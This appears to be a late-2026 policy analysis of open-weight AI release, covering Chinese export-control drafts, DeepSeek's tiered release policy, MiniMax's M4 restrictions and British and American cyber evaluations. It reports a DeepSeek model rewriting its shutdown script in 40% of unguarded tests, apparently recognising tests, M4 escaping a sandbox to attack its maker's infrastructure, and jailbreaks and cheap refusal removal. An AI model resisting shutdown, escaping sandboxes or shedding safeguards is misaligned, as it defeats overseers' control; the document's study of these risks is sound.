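- Developers of strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face substantive export controls.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a tightly controlled group.

Huang Li, whose research has support from a major state fund, prefers a negative list of models that nobody may publish. It would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

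Chen's categories depend largely on how important a technology is to the Chinese state. Huang's depend on what a stranger could do with the weights, which is very close to the proliferation argument. Huang's list is too broad if read literally. Almost any model that programs well can find some software flaws, so the list would cover most of the leading open models, including many already published. Huang would need a threshold for how much help a model must give before it counts. Chen's scheme leaves a similar amount to the judgement of the officials who decide what is "strategic".

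Neither proposal is law, but by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience.

### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. In Announcement No. 48 (2026), they listed 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

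The ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons. Its spokesperson told Xinhua that AI techniques for generating malicious code could harm both national security and "humanity's common security" if non-state groups obtained them. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) lists preventing "improper proliferation" among the ministry's stated aims. The ministry's Chinese term for proliferation, *kuosan* (扩散), also appears in the Chinese name of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing therefore shares some vocabulary with the Western specialists, though it also applies the term to solar technology.

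The main AI provisions fall into four groups.

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export ban | Models that developers trained on China's "core data"; high-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work; AI-driven generation of malicious code |
| Export licence | Models that developers trained on "important data"; the core technology of very large or highly ranked models; agents above certain performance levels; AI-assisted discovery of software flaws; some chip and computing-cluster technology |
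| Automatic licence or similar | Open-sourcing AI technology; putting a restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad; joint research with foreign resources; work on international standards |
| No export control | Technology already public through open source or academic papers; access through an API, website or app; lightweight versions on users' own devices |

In the draft export ban, "core" describes the data used to train a model. Under China's data law, core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or other major public interests, while "important data" is a broader and less sensitive category. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), one analyst says the draft prohibits "core large models", which sounds like a ban on exporting the best Chinese models. The draft's wording is narrower, as reproduced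 in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The ban could cover a small model that a company trained on secret state data, but it would not cover a huge model trained on public text, at least on these grounds.

A model's core technology would also need a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions: its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or its capabilities rank among the world's top ten. The Biden administration used the same training threshold in its short-lived rule on closed weights.

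荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, applied these conditions to current models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but qualifies by its ranking. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's machines. The other models have open versions, and their published weights are already outside the controls.

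Size and ranking are crude measures of danger. A smaller model with specialist training might help more with a cyberattack than a much larger general one. The top-ten condition also stops applying to a model once ten better ones exist. Seger and colleagues avoided this problem by not using the word "frontier". The ministry plans to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, which makes sense for protecting a commercial lead but not for preventing misuse.

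It is also unclear how the ban on "AI-driven malicious code generation" would apply to general-purpose models. Officials might apply it only to specialised attack tools. If they applied it to every model that can write working exploits, the ban could eventually cover most frontier models and would matter more for open release than any of the numerical thresholds.

#### When publishing weights counts as an export

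Publishing a restricted model's weights for the first time appears to count as an export under the draft. The ministry lists "open-sourcing AI technology" among the technology exports that will receive automatic licences, and open-sourcing would not need a licence if it weren't an export. The exemption for open source covers only technology that has "already" entered the public domain.

This fits the ministry's general test of whether restricted technology leaves China. The ministry excludes APIs because their users receive only answers, whereas someone abroad who downloads the weights has the technology.

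The interim rules support the same reading. Since 16 October, companies have had to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences to use Chinese technology abroad. A free licence that lets anyone in the world use a model seems to require registration. A week after the rules took effect, Yuyuan Tantian (2026) reported in *"中国AI禁令"是怎么回事* that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

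The registration form is poorly suited to open release. It asks for the recipient's details and the destination country, but a developer who posts a file online has no particular recipient. The form works much better for acquisitions, the kind of deal that 荣 thinks helped prompt the new controls. Manus, a Chinese start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the sale. In such cases, officials want to know who is buying the technology, and they can still stop the sale.

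The ministry promises to approve open releases almost as soon as a company files. This automatic licence gives officials notice, and perhaps a chance to call the company, but it isn't a safety review. The draft is looser on this point than Chen's proposal, which would require a security assessment before a frontier model is published. Banned technologies presumably don't qualify for automatic approval, since Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export them at all.

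The Commerce Ministry had already written a stricter rule for rare-earth technology. In October 2025, it exempted technology that was already public, but threatened penalties for anyone who disclosed controlled technology to the public without permission (商务部, 2025). This closes a loophole, since a company could otherwise free its technology from control by posting it online. The AI announcement contains no such threat, but the rare-earth notice belongs to a different legal system. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026), in *AI企业出海（三）*, describes two parallel sets of rules, one for the technology catalogue and one for dual-use goods and technology under the Export Control Law.

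The American publication exemption lets a US company publish weights without telling export officials, whereas the Chinese draft would at least require the developer to file a form before uploading them. After publication, neither country's export rules restrict further copies.

The draft also gives companies a reason to publish. A Chinese developer that wants to install a closed, restricted model on a foreign bank's own servers would need a licence that officials could refuse. If the developer published the weights first, under an automatic licence, the bank could download them freely. Anyone mainly worried about misuse would prefer the private installation, because the bank is one known customer and publication gives the model to everyone. The ministry seems to accept this to keep the open-source industry that Beijing has promoted since 2017.

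In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai. The ministry promises further help for exports between WAICO members when those exports serve training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. Membership could therefore become a practical advantage when models stay unpublished.

#### Since the comment period closed

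Comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. The announcement keeps the registration requirement in force until the ministries formally revise the catalogue and bring it into effect, so automatic licensing for open releases remains a proposal.

The ministries could still change the terms. Lawyers told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had already adjusted some of the AI provisions between the early drafts and October, after hearing from companies. The lawyers were mostly waiting for clearer operating instructions. The announcement describes what companies must submit to register but gives no grounds for refusing a registration, so it is unclear what officials would do with one that causes concern.

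Chinese companies have meanwhile kept publishing model weights. Alibaba released those of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December, but the model has 35 billion parameters, far below the 2 trillion threshold, so its release is weak evidence of how officials would treat a larger model.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for deciding which models to release. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights and said it aimed to manage the risks of publication while preserving the benefits. But it will no longer assume that a model it offers online is also fit to download. DeepSeek now approves the two forms of release separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

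DeepSeek assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model deceiving people, copying itself or resisting attempts to change its goals. For each kind, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek asks about tendency because a model that can deceive people poses a different problem from one that is also inclined to.

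The company then compares the model with its rivals. In any one risk domain, call the level of the strongest downloadable model *O* and the level of the leading closed models *F*. If the new model's level is *x*, then:

- the model is L1 if *x* < *O*
- the model is L2 if *O* ≤ *x* < *F*
- the model is L3 if *x* ≥ *F*

If the best open model scored 60 on a cyberattack test and the best closed model scored 80, a new DeepSeek model that scored 70 would be L2 for cyberattacks. The same model might be L1 for biology, because DeepSeek grades each domain separately and ignores overall rankings. Anyone who downloads the weights gets all of the model's abilities, so in practice the domain with the strictest tier determines whether DeepSeek can publish the model.

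| Tier | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1 | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, strictly applies its safeguards, considers a staged release and obtains its ethics committee's explicit approval |
| L3 | The red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally, and the committee approves |

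A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek drew its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The comparison with rivals mostly determines how much scrutiny a model gets, while DeepSeek uses the red-line analysis to judge how dangerous the model would be in absolute terms. DeepSeek therefore does not automatically keep an L3 model closed. It could publish a model that beat every closed rival at persuasion, for example, if it concluded that the remaining risk was comfortably below the red line.

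If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release. It may then pause, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

#### Testing without the server's safeguards

Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it with the safeguards on its servers switched off. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛*, the aim is to approximate the conditions in which outsiders will use the weights. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists this test among the conditions for L2, but 刘 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe it as a requirement for every open-weight candidate.

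DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to assess a version of its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Evaluators who tested only the hosted version would have recorded less than a third of the rate that someone with the weights might see.

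Testing a model with its filters off is less demanding than testing it after malicious fine-tuning, which Tse and colleagues recommend. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't describe a requirement for testing after such fine-tuning.

DeepSeek says it will favour safeguards that keep working after release. The obvious candidate is filtering the training data, which the company already lists among its measures. Licence terms are much weaker. According to 程, DeepSeek's licences and terms of use cover the harms in the policy, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company mostly publishes weights under the MIT licence, which places almost no conditions on how people use them. DeepSeek would have to change or add to that licence before its terms could forbid much.

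#### Where the policy depends on judgement

Assigning a tier requires a good deal of judgement. DeepSeek needs comparable measurements of its own model and rival models, including closed ones that it may only be able to test through an API. It isn't obvious what a single scale for loss of control would measure. The definitions also assume that *F* is higher than *O*. If an open model overtook the closed ones in some domain, a new model that fell between them would satisfy the definitions of both L1 and L3.

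A model's level also depends on what competitors have already released. In the example above, DeepSeek's model scores 70 and is L2. If a competitor had published an open model that scored 72 the day before, DeepSeek's unchanged model would be L1 and no longer need the committee's approval on that basis. Publishing it would add less danger, but small additions can build up over many releases. DeepSeek has partly anticipated this by having its evaluators record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but it isn't clear how large the cumulative contribution can become before it changes a decision.

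L2 will probably be the usual tier for DeepSeek's flagship models. A company that succeeds in publishing the world's best open model will reach or pass *O*, so L1 is mostly for smaller models and models that lag behind a rival's. L3 begins when DeepSeek catches up with the leading closed models in a dangerous field. *F* counts only closed models that outsiders can use, so models that American companies keep entirely to themselves don't raise it. If those companies hold back their strongest models, DeepSeek will reach L3 sooner.

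The decision to publish an L3 model then depends on the safety margin. DeepSeek has not said publicly how large the margin must be or how it will measure it. Its evaluators have to estimate the likelihood and severity of harms that may never have happened, and two competent teams could easily disagree. 程 doubts that anyone yet knows how to quantify the margin. DeepSeek promises a model card with each release, summarising the test results and its reasons for publishing. Outsiders could check whether those reasons make sense but not the margin itself, which the company will record internally.

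DeepSeek's ethics committee makes the decision. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so several will have spent months building the model or preparing to sell it. The committee can invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. 刘 points out that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

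DeepSeek's policy is still stricter about open weights than the US government's August framework. DeepSeek gives an extra review to open models, which the US review does not cover.

### Safety motives and commercial motives

In December, MiniMax unveiled M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, and restricted some of its abilities in the public release. A small number of approved Chinese research institutions will get those abilities separately, according to the Global Times report *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026).

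MiniMax gave unusually specific reasons for not releasing M4 in full. In MiniMax's tests, the model broke modern, peer-reviewed cryptographic schemes with no publicly known breaks. It found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely deployed open-source code. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing software, and to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, so the company strengthened its defences. A company that only wanted to sell API access would have little need to describe an attack on its own systems, although calling a model too dangerous to release in full is also good advertising.

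If MiniMax restricts these abilities only with filters on its servers, the restriction will end when it publishes the full weights. Ma reports that MiniMax and DeepSeek have moved towards delaying the release of their weights, which would give defenders time to fix the flaws that M4 can find.

MiniMax's decision to keep the full model within Chinese institutions suggests that misuse was not its only concern. It could have offered the same access to vetted researchers in Singapore or Britain, whose software has many of the same flaws. The restriction looks more like Chen's highest tier, in which national security determines who gets access. M4 also exceeds the draft catalogue's parameter threshold, and the catalogue would require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, so MiniMax may simply have been following the rules it expects.

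Alibaba's closed models are easier to explain by commercial motives. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press accounts of an internal dispute in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish weights in full and management prioritized API revenue. Alibaba later kept Qwen 3.7 closed. On 19 July, two days after Xi praised openness in Shanghai, the company announced that the next version would be open. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* gives Xi's speech as the likely reason. The danger of publishing a more capable model is unlikely to have fallen in those two days, so a change in risk probably doesn't explain the decision.

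Other Chinese companies face the same commercial pressure. Technicians at Moonshot told a writer for The Strategist in May that their researchers favoured open models, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. ByteDance publishes some models but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed. This has an obvious commercial benefit, and keeping an image generator closed can also make it harder for people to produce fake sexual images of real victims. But a company that keeps a model closed for commercial reasons may release it if that becomes more profitable.

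Beijing has so far let companies decide whether to release their models openly. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the July conference called an open-source ecosystem important for inclusive development but also asked governments to "respect enterprise's independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property. This is close to the White House's view that the developer should decide. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie had already called open and closed models the industry's "two legs" and said that together they would develop the ecosystem and protect national security.

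DeepSeek's policy will make safety motives harder to distinguish from commercial ones when a model reaches L3 in a dangerous field. Such a model has matched the best closed models in that field, and it will probably also be the one customers would pay the most for. If DeepSeek withholds the weights and sells unrestricted access through the API, outsiders will have good reason to suspect that the decision was commercial. The safety explanation would be more believable if the company also limited the dangerous ability in its paid service, let an independent evaluator see the margin, and published the weights once defences had improved.

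## How much danger a published model adds

DeepSeek's release tiers, like any estimate of marginal risk (the danger a release adds), depend on comparing a new model with the open and closed models people can already use. British and American government institutes have made many such comparisons since 2025, mostly for cyberattacks. A hacking test is safe to run on an isolated network and easy to score, because the model either gets in or doesn't. Nobody can test a biological attack that way, so there is much less evidence about biological risk.

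### How far open models trail at hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. The institute matched each open model to the older closed model it most resembled, then counted the months between their releases.

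Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks. A data analyst who knows little about security could do the easiest, while the hardest usually require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

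AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not at the frontier even when new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

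The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, although the 2026 figure is based on two models.

This kind of measurement gives the age of the closed model that today's best open model resembles, but the next catch-up may take a different amount of time. Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. The House committees' report puts Z.ai's newest model about level with Mythos Preview at building exploits, which is a hint that they may. The five-month lag is within AISI's range, but the finding comes from one company's test of one skill.

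The July figure may already be out of date. By 1 December, two AI models had solved the hardest network AISI has built, which has no deliberately planted flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

A gap measured in months leaves out price, which matters as well as ability because an attacker who can afford many attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. At list prices, one full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

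### What Kimi K3 could do

AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. They published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on two tests, partly because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run.

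One of these was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets partial credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

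Small differences on this test don't mean much, since the same model had scored 21% two weeks earlier in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). That report also gives scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was already on sale to the public. Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the best closed model but not very far behind an ordinary commercial one.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Four closed models had already completed the attack, and the best two did so in six and seven of their ten runs.

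One success in ten is a very rough estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. An attacker can try again, but each failure on a real network might set off an alarm. The simulated network has no alarms and no staff defending it, and its designers built in a route to the end, so it probably makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a careful company.

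Kimi K3 may have added more danger than its large gap behind the leading models suggests. The institutes switched off the closed models' server-side safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. An attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI would block has to choose between a guarded service, resold access and the best open model. For that attacker, the useful comparison is between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 was considerably more capable. Its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

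An earlier model in the series, Kimi K2.5 from January 2026, showed similar strengths and weaknesses. Lawfare cites an independent evaluation that found it competitive with the best closed models on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

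CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and assumes that:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises towards 100% as the model gets better and falls towards zero as the question gets harder. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties together, using 35 models' results on 16 benchmarks. This let it compare models of different ages on one scale, even though newer models get almost full marks on the older tests.

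On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Opus 4.6 therefore had about three times V4-Pro's odds on a typical task, and GPT-5.5 had more than ten times those odds.

V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by much more in some subjects than in others. It solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics contest, and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a software test that CAISI had never published, V4-Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On a set of hard hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71%, and CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score at 32% from a sample of the tasks. DeepSeek had chosen its own tests, whereas CAISI committed to its set before seeing any results. Developers also tend to tune their models towards well-known public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so unpublished tests are a better guide to how a model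 will do on new problems.

The measurements for two open models look like this:

| Open model | Tested by | Subject | Similar closed models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, as CAISI reports | DeepSeek's choice of tests | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
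| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Anyone worried about cyberattacks should use the hacking figures, not the combined ones. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, so a government that relied on the combined figures would have thought it had two more months than it did.

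CAISI has an interest in the results of its evaluations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan gave it the job of assessing "adversary" models, and when it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary said that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But AISI has no such assignment, and both institutes compared GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of the same closed model, Opus 4.6. Their agreement makes the hacking figures more credible than either institute's would be alone.

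CAISI's older tests show how quickly open models have improved at hacking. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, solved about 17% of the tasks in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. By December, CAISI had recorded scores of 40% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, almost 50% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and 74% for the closed GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-OSS on another hacking test, so neither was clearly ahead. A rule against only Chinese releases would have made little difference to what a criminal could download that winter.

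### An assessment that DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compares the August 2026 version of V4-Pro with the April version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the work and agreed the fee in advance, but had no say over the tests or the findings.

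V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. Under the release policy that DeepSeek summarised a week later, this would put the model in L1, the tier with the lightest conditions, in every area. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests, and Concordia thinks it may help users troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. That help would be useful to honest researchers and to someone planning an attack.

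The model was weakest at resisting deliberate manipulation. When testers adapted their prompts to get past its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. External guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology, but they are not included when someone downloads the model. Concordia reasonably concludes that a model with weaker dangerous abilities does not necessarily pose less risk in use.

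The unguarded model rewrote its shutdown script 40% of the time, but Concordia noticed that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test as a test. It might have behaved better or worse if it had thought the shutdown was real, so the 40% rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen outside a laboratory.

Concordia worked through an API and did not retrain the model, so even its unguarded results come from a model that still had its trained refusals. A skilled group with the weights could probably get more out of it.

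### Do any safeguards survive a download?

How much a downloaded model's trained refusals are worth depends on how the user asks and on whether anyone has altered the model.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. This looks like progress. DeepSeek's most secure model in September 2025 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common trick was used, compared with 8% for the American models that NIST tested alongside it. But CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits, without stating any malicious purpose, and it never refused. Its refusals seem to depend more on a stated bad intention than on the work itself. An attacker can leave the intention out, and a model that refused all such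 work couldn't help honest security researchers with it.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored how willingly and fully the model answered but did not check whether the answers were right, so the result does not show how much an attacker would learn.

All of these results concern an unaltered model. CAISI notes that someone who hosts the weights can get around the safeguards, however well they resist prompts. Testers spent $4,400 removing most refusals from a Z.ai model, a cost that would not deter a ransomware gang.

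#### Testing the worst case first

A developer can assume that a model's safeguards will fail and measure how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this for GPT-OSS in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It may have been slightly ahead of other open models in biology, but it did not greatly advance what open models can do.

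OpenAI published the weights partly because of this study. The result was reassuring because GPT-OSS was not capable enough to be very dangerous, but the result doesn't show that any safeguard held. The same test on a model as capable as Mythos Preview might well show that its developer should not publish it. The researchers also worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, and they could try only the techniques they knew of in 2025.

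#### Leaving the knowledge out

The best evidence that a safeguard can last comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study that trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats from their training data. The study then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with defences added after training, and they did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

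Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in that study. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology, or relearn it from fewer examples. Tse and colleagues add that researchers have not established which training texts produce which abilities, or how to scale reliable methods for finding the texts to remove. So far, there is little evidence that filtering works on the largest models.

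Other researchers are trying to build refusals more deeply into a finished model, so that removing them would take almost as much effort as training the model again. The framework by Tse and colleagues describes no method that achieves this robustly, and it warns that the tests reviewers use can make such safeguards look more durable than they are. It also cites evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed.

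Safeguards can also weaken by accident. In experiments, training models on harmless, commonly used data has made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records could make it less safe and might not notice unless it repeated the safety tests.

### The thinner evidence on biology

AISI says that nobody should infer anything about other subjects from its hacking results. In biology, most published evidence consists of knowledge tests and counts of refusals, which do not show that a person with a model could make a weapon.

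The baseline risk is already significant, partly because biologists use many specialised AI tools besides chatbots. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Of 375 biological tools in a survey, only 3% had any safeguards.

Either side could cite these figures. If dangerous tools are already available, one more open chatbot may add little danger. But specialised tools are hard for beginners to use, and a capable chatbot could explain how to use them. Researchers would learn more from an experiment than from another quiz. They could give some volunteers an open model and others only a web search, then compare how well each group did on harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills to dangerous work.

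### What attackers have done so far

By September 2026, the worst fears about AI and hacking had not come true. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about frontier AI, but that attacks had not risen comparably. An NCSC official expected this to change because attackers could use AI agents more freely than defenders.

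On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks are software that lets an AI agent operate hacking tools by itself, and security staff originally used them to test their own defences. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

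The NCSC's statement is good evidence that criminals are using open models in real attacks, but it does not show how much danger those models add. The agency named open models and resold access to closed ones as alternatives, but did not say how often attackers used each. If nobody had published capable weights, some attackers would have paid a reseller, and others might have given up or used older models. A closed provider can at least shut down a reseller's accounts once it finds them. The frameworks were spreading at the same time, so the timing of the rise doesn't show that the summer's open releases caused it.

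The agency was also fairly calm about what the attackers can do, since none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and the frameworks gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach. The frameworks did make attackers faster and more thorough, at very little cost. An attacker can now find in minutes an exposed password that might have gone unnoticed for years. So far, the main effect seems to be more attacks of familiar kinds. This is still a serious change for a town council with poor security, because its best protection may have been that no attacker had bothered to look for weaknesses.

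Ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks the NCSC has seen. The frameworks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the agency warns that future ones may be stealthier. This weakens the case for describing today's open models as weapons. But many organisations don't follow good practice, and the NCSC can describe only the attacks that someone noticed. Good practice would also be less effective against a model that could regularly find unknown flaws, because there would be no patch to install.

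### Time to patch: an illustrative example

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. If defenders can use the best closed model first, they can find and fix the flaws it reveals before everyone else has an equally capable model without its safeguards. A formula shows when this works. The numbers for *p* and *g* in this example are invented.

Let *p* be the number of months defenders need to patch their systems once they have early access to the closed model. Let *g* be the number of months before an equally capable open model appears. Then:

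exposure = max(0, *p* − *g*)

The "max" keeps exposure from falling below zero, because defenders who finish early are never exposed. Suppose defenders need four months, so *p* = 4.

- If the open model arrives after six months, *p* − *g* is −2, so exposure is zero. Defenders have two months to spare.
- If the open model arrives after two months, exposure is two months. During that time, attackers have a model that can exploit flaws which defenders have not yet repaired.

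If patching took the same four months, AISI's measured gaps would have left defenders two to six months to spare in 2025 and zero to three in July 2026. Under these assumptions, defenders would not have been exposed in either period, but at the low end of the 2026 range any delay in patching would have exposed them.

The formula also shows that defenders can gain as much by patching a month faster as by persuading a developer to wait a month. The NCSC urges organisations to patch within hours, which would shorten patching time (*p*). Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai extended the wait (*g*) for GLM-5.3's weights by letting vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then opening the API, and publishing the weights last.

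In practice, *p* varies among defenders. A browser maker may send out a repair in days, while a hospital may run equipment that its manufacturer no longer updates. Early access is also uneven. Washington's June ban on Anthropic's models cut off defenders in partner countries, and their loss of access would not have delayed the release of an open model.

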